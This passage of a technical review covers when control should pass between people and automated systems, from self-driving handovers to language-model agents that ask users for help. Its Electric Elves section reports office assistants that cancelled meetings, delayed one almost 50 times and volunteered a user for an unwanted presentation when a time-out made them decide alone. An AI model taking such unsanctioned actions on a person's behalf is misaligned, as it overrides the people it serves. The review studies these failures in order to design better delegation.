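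A request can stay open for more than one step. The state then needs a "requested" flag, which gives three values: H, M, and M with an open request. One flag is enough if the driver is equally likely to respond at every step. If the probability changes with time, the state must count the steps since the request. In the three-step trip, suppose the car incurs a penalty of 1 once, leaves the request open and withdraws it if traffic appears. The driver then needs to respond with a probability of only about 0.70 per step for the request to be worthwhile.

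Wray and colleagues combine delay and failure in one function, ρ. It gives the probability of each possible controller at the next step, given the state, who is in control now and whom the system wants in control. Because the current controller keeps driving during a transfer, even a certain one arrives one step late. In the notation used here, a request pays if

ρ · E_M[ v_{t+1}(s′, M) − v_{t+1}(s′, H) ] ≥ h,

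where ρ is now the probability that control reaches the driver. This is the h/p rule again, except that the advantage starts at the next step. At the beginning of the three-step trip the average in brackets is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.665, which is less than 1, so no value of ρ makes the request worthwhile. Because ρ can vary with the state, the same planner can allow for a transfer that is likely to work on an empty motorway and unlikely to work at a busy junction.

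### What happened in an office

The best-documented failures of simple rules for transferring control come from Electric Elves, the team of office software assistants mentioned earlier. Each assistant managed one person's meetings. Its hardest decision was whether its user would arrive on time, and it could decide for itself, ask the user or postpone the meeting. Looking back on the project in *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) write that they had planned to study coordination among software agents, and that the question of how much the agents should decide alone came up unexpectedly.

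Scerri and colleagues describe the first version. Each assistant learned two decision trees from its user's answers, one for what to do and one for whether to ask first. When the second tree called for asking, the assistant waited for a reply, however long it took, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time-out: after five minutes without a reply, the assistant acted alone. Performance improved, but continuous use led to four serious failures:

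- One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after the time-out forced it to choose.
- A third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he didn't want to give, through a combination of overgeneralising and the time-out.

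Response times varied too much for one fixed time-out to work. Users took an average of five minutes to answer a dialog box at their workstation, an hour to answer on a handheld device and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If the chance of a reply is the same in every minute, the probability of a reply within five minutes is 63% at the workstation, 8% on the handheld device and 0.2% for a presentation. By the h/p rule, asking is then worthwhile only if the user's answer is worth at least 1.6, 12.5 or about 580 times the loss from asking, respectively.

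The second version replaced the learned rules with a Markov decision process. Its state includes who controls the decision, whether that person has replied, and the time. The assistant can ask someone, wait, postpone the meeting or decide for itself, and it can take back a decision it has already passed to the user. There is a penalty for waiting, which grows as people sit in the meeting room, and a separate penalty for each postponement.

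Scerri and colleagues also worked out that an assistant should stop waiting and take the decision back once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the benefit of having the user decide. If each minute of waiting does the same harm and the chance of a reply never changes, a wait that was worth starting is worth continuing indefinitely, because the prospects after ten minutes are the same as they were at the start. A time-out makes sense only if waiting becomes more harmful or a reply becomes less likely. For example, waiting becomes more harmful as a car nears the end of the road that its automated controller can handle, because each further second leaves less room for a safe alternative.

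Postponing is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate. An unresponsive user won't answer in the extra time, and a very responsive one would have answered anyway. For a small meeting in which the user has an active part, the researchers calculated the following expected utilities, where higher is better:

| User's location | Decide alone | Ask and wait | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
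|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Meeting room | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Outside the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |

The huge losses come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so their exact size means little. The ranking is more informative, with asking the user while keeping a way to take the decision back beating both deciding alone and waiting without limit. In a large meeting where the user only listens and is outside the department, asking first and deciding alone are both worth 14.6.

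Ten people used the new version between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were delayed, and the assistants usually made at least half of those delays on their own. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the earlier failures recurred. The remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

This is rare evidence from months of daily use, but it compares successive versions in the researchers' own group, and the two versions differed in more than the planning method. The new one effectively banned a fourth postponement of the same meeting, which would have prevented the 50 delays even without a decision process. Some users also began to arrive a minute or two early so that their assistant wouldn't decide they were late and delay the meeting. A fixed human policy leaves out this kind of change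 in behaviour.

The full decision process was unnecessary for choosing a presenter, because the costs and response patterns hardly varied between meetings. The researchers replaced it with three lines of code that asked the team leader and then decided. In a replay of past cases, bidding closed within a few hours of when it had under the decision process. In simulations with randomly generated teams, however, the best plan involved more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases.

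### A driver who overrules the machine

In the model of Wray and colleagues, control changes only when the system initiates it, but real drivers can take the wheel at any time. Compared with leaving the machine in control for that step, a driver's takeover changes the expected cost by λ2 − D_t(s). On the clear road at t = 0, it lowers the cost by 0.165. In traffic at t = 2, it raises the cost by 3.5, because the step has a cost of 4.5 under the driver instead of 2 under the machine, and the change of control adds 1. If the designer knows the probability of such takeovers in each state, the recursion can include them by averaging over the two outcomes.

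Drivers can also refuse to give the wheel back. Suppose the driver in the three-step trip agrees to a takeback with some fixed probability each time the car asks, and a refusal carries no penalty of its own. The initial handover is then worthwhile only if that probability is at least 0.52. The car therefore has a reason not to hand over to a driver who often refuses, even on a road that the driver handles better than the car does.

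*Flip Co-op*, by Banik and Hovakimyan, gives the human more authority than the machine. When the human is in control, control passes to the machine only if both act. When the machine is in control, the human can try to override it alone, which works with probability p, or the machine can request a handover at the same time, which makes the transfer certain. The human's move costs h and the machine's costs a. With the machine in control, the useful options are:

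| Who acts | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Neither | Q_M |
| Human alone | h + p Q_H + (1 − p) Q_M |
| Both | h + a + Q_H |

(In their timing, the cost of the present step still depends on who held control when it began, so Q_H and Q_M differ only in what happens afterwards.)

Overriding alone beats doing nothing if D ≥ h/p, the rule derived above. It beats an agreed handover if (1 − p)D ≤ a, because the machine's move is then not worth the extra certainty. Both conditions can hold together only if h/p ≤ a/(1 − p), which simplifies to

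p ≥ h/(h + a).

With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6, and an override is never optimal when p is below it. Even when p is above the threshold, an override is worthwhile only if D is also in the right range. In an example in the longer 2026 paper, *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan calculate a threshold of 0.636, but overrides become optimal only at about p = 0.68. At p = 0.9, they are optimal in 32 of 40 steps.

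The threshold compares two ways for the human to gain control, and is of little use in deciding whether the human should have it. If a is zero, the threshold equals 1, and an agreed handover is always at least as good as an override. Since a computer's request may carry almost no penalty, a well-informed machine would rarely leave the human to override it.

The human's veto has little effect in this model either. Both parties minimise the same cost with the same information, so the human agrees to every takeback that lowers the cost, and the model can't represent the stubborn driver. *Flip Co-op* offers a version in which the two have different costs, based on a single function that tracks both parties' incentives. But for the steps on which the human is in control, such a function exists only if both put the same value on having one rather than the other in charge, and they would be likely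 to disagree about that.

There is also a mistake in the published rule for keeping the machine in control. The proof compares an agreed handover with an override but never with doing nothing. Minimising over all the options in the table shows that the machine should keep control as long as

D < min( h/p, h + a ).

The printed rule uses only h/p, which is too high if p is below the threshold. With h = 0.3, a = 0.2 and p = 0.3, the rule keeps the machine in control until D reaches 1.0, although an agreed handover would be worthwhile once D reaches 0.5.

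### What the override probability measures

The three papers give p different meanings. In *Flip Co-op*, it represents the human's intent. The shorter 2026 paper by Banik and Hovakimyan treats it as the human's inclination to override. *Flip-Team* defines it as the chance that an attempt succeeds, which may be below 1 because, for example, the interface is slow.

The h/p rule is correct only when p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, because an attempt incurs the cost h whether or not it succeeds. If p is instead the chance that the human makes an attempt at all, there is no cost when the human does nothing. The expected saving is then p(D − h), which is positive for any p > 0 whenever D exceeds h.

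The difference matters when someone estimates p from data. The method in the shorter paper counts how often the human chose to override when the machine was in control and had not requested a handover. If a driver steps in on three of ten such occasions and succeeds every time, the estimate is 0.3, but the probability of success is 1. With h = 0.3, the human advantage required for the car to rely on an override would then be 1.0, when it should be 0.3.

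### Does the best controller depend on the state?

Banik and Hovakimyan's formulas for continuous states apply to linear systems, in which each controller multiplies the error by a fixed factor at every step. Suppose the error is a single number x, the human reduces it to bx and the machine to cx, and every cost is proportional to x². The values are then proportional to x² as well, say P_H x² and P_M x², and the recursion only has to update the two coefficients. The human advantage is

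D(x) = (c² P_M − b² P_H) x²,

where the coefficients are those of the next step. The cost of an override is hx², so x² cancels from the comparison. The best controller is the same whether the error is a centimetre or ten metres, and the designer can compute it before the system starts.

*Flip-Team* lists this independence of the state among its main results. The result is correct when the state is a single number, but it relies on switching costs that are proportional to the square of the error. The effort of looking up and taking the wheel doesn't scale that way. With a fixed handover cost, x² would no longer cancel, so a large error could justify a handover that a small one would not.

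When the state contains two or more numbers, the independence fails even under the papers' own cost assumption. Suppose a drone has a height error x and a speed error y, the human advantage is 2x² + 0.2y², and an override is worthwhile if this exceeds 0.5(x² + y²). If the drone is at the wrong height but the right speed, the advantage is 2x² and the threshold is 0.5x², so the human should take over. If it is at the right height but the wrong speed, the advantage is 0.2y² and the threshold is 0.5y², so the machine should keep control. *Flip-Team* acknowledges that the comparison can change sign in this way when it discusses a two-dimensional vehicle, but its conclusion repeats the general claim.

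When the best controller depends on the state, the value in the recursion is the lower of two quadratic functions. This is usually not quadratic, so a single matrix of coefficients can't store it exactly. The published formulas then apply one choice to every state. The result is still the cost of a possible plan, at least for that step, but it may not be the cost of the best one.

The shorter paper's formula for linear systems also omits a cost. When control passes from human to machine, the formula includes h + a in the decision but not in the resulting value. *Flip Co-op* has the same omission in its linear formula, although its general recursion includes the cost. *Flip-Team* restores the cost for linear systems, but its general formula has the human's future value where it should have the machine's. These look like writing errors, and the theory doesn't depend on them, but anyone who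 programs the formulas as printed will get the wrong values.

In the three-step trip, if the cost of takebacks is counted in the decisions but left out of the values, the calculated cost of starting with a handover is 2.885 instead of 3.075. The 0.19 difference is the expected cost of takebacks, which happen in 19% of trips. The human advantage at the start then appears to be 1.355 instead of 1.165, so a car with a handover cost of 1.3 would hand over when it should not.

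### The simulated results

In the shorter paper's 30-step drone test, optimal switching had a total cost 6% lower than the human alone and 11% lower than the machine alone. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, which don't match its table.

The reported switching policy doesn't quite match the theory either. In this test p is 0.3 for the first nine steps, below the threshold h/(h + a) of 0.6, so an override can't be the best option there. Yet the paper describes the human as trying to override the machine throughout the early steps. The drone's state has two parts, height and speed, so the best controller may depend on them, but the published policy is a single schedule in which the human keeps control until about step 21 and then hands over to the machine.

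*Flip-Team* adds a simulated car that has to stay in the centre of its lane. The measure here is an upper limit on the total cost for a starting error of a given size.

| Policy | Cost limit |
|---|---|
| Machine throughout | 270.2 |
| Switching at fixed intervals | 230.2 |
| Human throughout | 222.5 |
| Optimal switching, machine in control first | 219.8 |
| Optimal switching, human in control first | 219.5 |

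Banik and Hovakimyan emphasise the 18.65% reduction compared with the machine alone. Most of that comes from using the human at all, since switching is only a little over 1% better than the human alone. The car example also can't test overrides. Its costs put the threshold at 0.67, and p is 0.6, so every worthwhile transfer is agreed. In both simulations the human is a fixed formula with a known p, so neither provides evidence about how often real people respond to a request, ignore it or take the wheel unasked.

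## Large problems and controllers that keep learning

Backward induction computes a value for every state, including states the car will never reach. In the road simulations described earlier, the state could consist of four cells, the one under the car and the three ahead of it. Each cell is road, grass, stone or another car, which gives 4⁴ = 256 states. Each additional row of three cells within sensor range multiplies this number by 64.

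| Rows in view | Cells | States | Multiplications for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 256 | 2 million |
| 3 | 10 | 1.05 million | 8 billion |
| 6 | 19 | 275 billion | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

The last column assumes that at most 192 states can follow any given state, because there are three steering choices and 64 possible new rows. A million states are still easy to handle, since an ordinary computer does eight billion multiplications in seconds. With six rows in view, the values for a single step would fill more than four terabytes. Most of that work would also be wasted, because a million trips of 20 steps visit at most 20 million states, fewer than one in 10,000.

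### Replacing the table

The usual remedy is a function that estimates a state's value from its features, such as the number of stones ahead. The designer can fit it backwards, in the same order as before:

1. Choose a sample of states, for example from recorded trips.
2. For each sampled state and each previous controller, compute q_M and q_H at the last step and keep the smaller.
3. Fit a function, such as a neural network, to these numbers.
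4. Go back one step and repeat, reading v_{t+1} from the fitted function.

If each fit is off by at most ε in every state, the errors add up during backward induction, and the estimated cost of everything after the first step is off by at most ε(L − 1). As with a mistaken human policy, the chosen rule then costs at most twice that much more than the best rule, or 2ε(L − 1). This bound is 4ε in the three-step trip, where the best handover lowers the cost by 0.165 compared with leaving the machine in control. So ε must be below about 0.04 to guarantee any benefit from switching.

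Nobody can check that condition on 275 billion states. Fitting keeps the average error over the sample small, but the error in a rare state can still be large. Errors matter only where they change a choice, which happens near the edges of the no-switch band. At the start of the three-step trip, underestimating the human advantage on a clear road by a little over 0.165 would cancel the handover. In traffic the advantage is −2.575, so an error would have to exceed 1.575 to prevent a takeback.

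If the designer can't write down the transition probabilities, reinforcement learning can estimate q_M and q_H from experience. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for whoever acted towards the cost of that step plus the lower of the two estimates at the next state. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti train a "manager" this way in *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*. The manager observes the state, who acted and what happened, but not the individual actions. It doesn't need them because actions enter the recursion only through averages. The agents it manages can move differently, covering one, two or three cells of a grid per turn. They report that the manager clearly outperformed other ways of delegating. Their model has no switching cost, so a designer who wants one has to add the previous controller to the state.

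The exact table gives an optimal switching policy, which is never worse than leaving either party in control throughout. Neither guarantee holds with a fitted function. Q-learning, the method just described, converges with a table if it keeps trying both controllers in every state, but it may not converge with a neural network. The regret bounds for learning the human policy also assume a table.

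Learned rules can perform worse than simple ones. Bakos (2021), in *Optimizing driving entity switching of semi-automated vehicles under automation degradation*, simulated a car whose sensors could fail and which could leave the conditions it was built for. A deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network, performed worse than a hand-made decision tree. Bakos concludes that this method can't learn an optimal policy from a reward function based on intuition. One bachelor's thesis is weak evidence for a claim this general, and the failure could come from the reward or from the learning. Backward induction would show which on a small version of the problem, because it gives the exact optimum for the same reward.

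### Training the machine for its share of the road

So far the machine policy has been fixed. Its developers usually trained it to drive everywhere, so it spent part of its training on states that the human will handle. This is wasteful if more skill in one state means less skill in another.

Suppose the developers of the machine in the three-step trip could instead have built a specialist that is better in traffic and much worse on clear roads. The trip starts on a clear road with the machine in control, and the other costs are as before.

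| Machine | Cost per clear step | Cost per traffic step | Machine throughout | Best switching policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | 1 | 2 | 3.24 | 3.075 |
| Specialist | 3 | 1 | 8.52 | 2.86 |

The specialist makes the better partner, although the all-rounder performs better alone. The specialist also makes the car more dependent on the driver. If each request carries a penalty of 1 whether or not the driver responds, the specialist is the better choice only when drivers respond to more than about 91.5% of requests.

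Training the machine policy and the switching policy together is circular, because the best choice of each depends on the other. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) handles this with an actor-critic method. The critic is a network that estimates the expected cost of letting each party act, and the switching policy usually picks the party with the lower estimate. The actor is the machine policy, which shifts probability towards actions with lower estimated cost.

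Training has two stages. The first uses only recordings of the human driving alone, so the untrained machine never drives. To correct for the difference between the two drivers, the method weights each recorded action by the machine's current probability of taking it divided by the human's. If the human brakes in some state 30% of the time and the machine would brake 90% of the time, each recorded braking counts three times. In the second stage the human and the machine drive together, and the machine learns only from steps on which it is in control. This stage can capture changes in the human's behaviour that the recordings don't contain.

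The weighting works only if the human sometimes takes each action the machine might need. The simulated human in the experiments always steers towards the cell that looks best, so the recordings leave out many actions, and the machine has to learn about those in the second stage.

The test road has three lanes, 19 visible cells and trips of 20 steps. Grass costs 2, a stone 4 and a car 10. Each driver mistakes certain obstacles for clear road:

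| Scenario | Human overlooks | Machine overlooks | Control cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Cars | Grass | None |
| II | Cars | Nothing | 1 per machine step |
| III | Grass, and cars just after a switch | Stones | 1 per human step |

In the first two scenarios, the jointly trained pair had lower costs than the human alone or a machine trained to drive alone. The machine drove about 45% of the time in scenario I and 25% in scenario II, where each step it drove added to the cost. A simpler method, which learned a switching policy around a fixed machine, did about as well in both. Joint training was better only in scenario III. In one trip there, the fixed machine handed control to the human before a stone and the human then overlooked a car, while the jointly trained machine kept control.

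The tie in the first two scenarios probably reflects how the machines fail. A machine that can't see grass gains little from specialising, because training can't make it see grass. The advantage in scenario III may also have a simpler cause. The switching policy there depends only on the visible cells, not on who drove at the previous step. With the augmented state (s,d), even the method with a fixed machine could learn that a driver who has just taken over overlooks cars. The experiments therefore show that the pair can adapt to such a driver, but not how much of that adaptation comes from training the machine.

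Straitouri and colleagues prove that the critic converges if the switching policy is fixed. Convergence of the whole method is an open question.

A machine that keeps improving after deployment also makes an existing switching table out of date. In the three-step trip, if the all-rounder's cost on a clear road falls from 1 to 0.93, the handover stops being worthwhile. The designer then has to run backward induction again with the new machine policy. *UniIntervene* (2026) deals with an earlier phase, in which a robot is still learning its task and people step in when it gets stuck. It describes a model that estimates the value of the robot's actions, detects stalled progress and produces a correction based on past interventions. In tests on real manipulation tasks, the robot succeeded more often and people had to intervene much less often.

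### What each design keeps fixed

Other designs divide the known and the learned parts differently. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, keep the machine's skills fixed and learn how a person responds to it. Their system has four levels of autonomy:

- The person performs the action.
- The machine asks for approval before acting.
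- The machine acts while a person watches and can override it.
- The machine acts alone.

At each step the planner picks an action and a level. The state includes the previous level, just as (s,d) includes the previous controller, so the planner can penalize a change of level. The system learns how likely approvals, refusals and overrides are from the responses it observes. It needs a person's permission before it tries a level that the current rules forbid.

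A simulated delivery robot repeated the same task across a campus. On the first trip, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. By trip 150, it no longer asked for approval and performed 87.5% of actions alone, leaving 12.5% to the person. It learned this from about 275 responses. Basich and colleagues prove that the system converges to the optimal level of autonomy in every state if the person's responses follow a fixed distribution, every situation keeps recurring, and the person would permit each intermediate level.

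The weakness is that the best level depends on what the person believes about the robot. Someone who underrates the robot and never permits a higher level holds it back permanently. Missing variables also cause trouble. If a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and can't tell them apart, a person's correct answers look random to it.

In *Lazy-MDPs*, Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022) fix a default policy and train an agent to improve on it. At each step the agent either leaves the action to the default policy or chooses one itself and incurs a penalty η. The optimal agent takes control exactly when the value of its best action exceeds the default policy's average value by more than η. This resembles the rule for the human advantage, but the penalty applies at every step the agent controls rather than at each change of controller, so the rule lacks a no-switch band.

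For the same reason, one of their results doesn't carry over to switching. They prove that the agent never acts if η is above the largest gain from taking control for a single step. With a switching cost, the gain from a single step can be a poor guide to whether a handover is worthwhile. In the three-step trip, letting the human drive for one step and then immediately taking control back raises the cost from 3.24 to 4.74, but the best handover lowers it to 3.075.

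In the Atari video game tests, the default policy pressed buttons at random. On *Private Eye*, the agent matched or beat a standard learning agent's score while choosing only 20% of the actions. On *Zaxxon*, it reached 80% of the standard agent's score while choosing less than 30% of the actions. A random default is much easier to work with than a person, who can tire or react to losing control.

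LONDI, from *All Language Models Large and Small* (Chen, Du and Mguni, 2024), learns when to call a large language model instead of a small one, with a penalty c for each call. Both models, Flan-T5-small and Flan-T5-large, are kept fixed and are tiny by current standards. On text-based tasks, the method reduced GPU use by up to 30%. A second version limits the number of large-model calls. In a task about building an electrical circuit, a tighter limit concentrated the calls in the hallway, where the agent has to find the right room. The convergence proof covers a form of Q-learning, but not the actor-critic method with neural networks used in the experiments. The switching method comes from *Timing is Everything* (2022), which applies it to a single agent that decides whether to act at all when each action carries a penalty.

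| Design | Fixed | Learned | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | Human and machine policies | Nothing | Human steps and switches |
| Straitouri and colleagues | Human policy, apart from changes after a switch | Machine policy and switching policy | Steps by either party |
| Basich and colleagues | Machine's skills | Human responses and permitted levels | Human effort and level changes |
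| Jacq and colleagues | Default policy | When to act and what to do | Steps of taking control |
| LONDI | Both language models | Switching policy | Calls to the large model |

### Handing work from one model to another

LONDI penalizes calls but not the change of model. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that the change matters for coding agents. A strong model that took over from a weak one, with the full record of the weak model's work, gave poor value for money. A weak model that took over from a strong one did better. Trimming the weak model's record helped the strong successor, but removing the strong model's record harmed the weak successor. The successor also inherits the files its predecessor changed. A single λ2 can't represent these effects, and the state would have to include the files and the record.

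The timing of the switch also matters. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) compares a learned handoff from a cheap model to a strong one with a handoff that always happens after 16 actions. Of 274 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the fixed rule solved 137 and the learned one solved 159, at similar cost. *AgentBaton* (2026) instead starts with the strong model and checks after each turn whether a cheaper one could finish.

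*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) uses the method closest to backward induction here. A junior model estimates the probability b that its answer will be correct, and can pass the task to a senior model once. The recursion compares the loss from passing the task on now with the loss from taking another step and then making a better-informed choice. The optimal rule is a threshold on b that changes with time. At the last step, if the senior model is right 90% of the time and the loss from calling it is a fifth of the loss from a wrong answer, the junior model should pass the task on when b is below 0.7. The test with real models used one constant threshold, so the recursion has been tried only in simulation.

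### Returning control to a user

A person is harder to plan for than a second model. The survey *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) lists acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and transferring control as the options an agent must choose between. It notes that researchers in adjustable autonomy have studied these choices for decades, and recommends their methods for today's agents. Its example is an assistant that may move a routine appointment but should not cancel an important meeting, a mistake close to the one made in the Electric Elves office.

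Few systems treat the choice as a sequential decision. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, covers nine systems that learn when or how to intervene and six that use rules or thresholds; the rest have a single fixed intervention. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the simplest threshold. If an error costs R times as much as the person's labour, the agent should ask the person whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R, which is 90% when R = 10. The rule treats each decision separately, so it ignores how asking now affects later steps.

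In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) do look ahead. Several agents share one person, and each lacks a fact that it could search for or ask the person about. Waiting time, searches, notifications and answers all have known costs. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because the person can reply while it works. Which question the person should answer first depends on every question in the queue, so no rule that scores each agent separately is optimal.

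Adding tasks soon makes the problem too large to solve exactly. A task with four units of other work and at most five failed searches has up to 90 states, four such tasks have 66 million, and ten have about 3 × 10¹⁹. Wang and colleagues therefore solve only single tasks and pairs exactly, and use the pairs to estimate how much tasks delay each other. Ten tasks form 45 pairs with 8,100 states each. On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the method's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules. It also had the lowest average cost in a test with language-model agents on purchasing tasks. The method is guaranteed to be optimal when at most two facts are missing, and to have a cost at most twice the optimum when only the person can supply the missing facts.

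Experiments with real users have mostly let the user decide when to switch control. In *CowPilot*, Ou, Huq and Wang (2025) tested people and an agent working together on five websites. Together they completed 95% of tasks, with people taking 15.2% of the steps. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) then tried to predict when people step in. They recorded 400 tasks by 20 people and found four styles of intervention, from users who almost never stepped in to users who took over late and kept control.

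On 85.3% of steps, their best model correctly predicted whether the user would intervene. Always predicting "no" is equally accurate because interventions are rare. The trained model better predicted the timing of interventions, but it still missed many or raised false alarms. In a follow-up with 16 people, the new agent's ratings were 36.8% higher than the earlier agent's, though only four of the participants had used both. Another limitation is that the model predicts when people do intervene, while a switching policy must be based on when they should.

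Some tests don't involve real users. In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026), agents learn when to defer to an expert, but a language model can play the expert. Such a test can't measure how much an interruption burdens a person.

### What a software agent would have to know

Backward induction needs a list of states. A web agent's state includes the page, the user's instructions and everything done so far, so nobody can list all the possible states. Wang and colleagues avoid this by describing each task only by the work left, the number of failed searches and the status of the question. Shaikh uses a single probability. Such summaries work when one uncertainty dominates, but they leave out much that matters in open-ended work, such as whether the agent can undo its last action.

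The burden of an interruption is also uncertain, and small changes in it can reverse the decision. Under the threshold rule, an agent that is 85% sure should act if an error is five times as bad as asking, and ask if it is ten times as bad. Mirsky and colleagues add that repeated requests wear people down, so the burden of the next question depends on how many came before. As with human driving time, a limit, such as five questions a day, may be easier to choose than a penalty for each question.

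The human policy is probably the hardest part. A driver at a parked van pulls out or brakes, but a user who gets control back can do almost anything. Even the averages that the recursion needs take data to estimate, and Guo and colleagues had only 11 recorded interventions from the users who tended to take over and keep control. Users also change the task as they go. Several participants didn't specify what they wanted, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent choosing something else. Handing control to such a user changes which outcomes count as costly, but backward induction needs the costs before the run begins.
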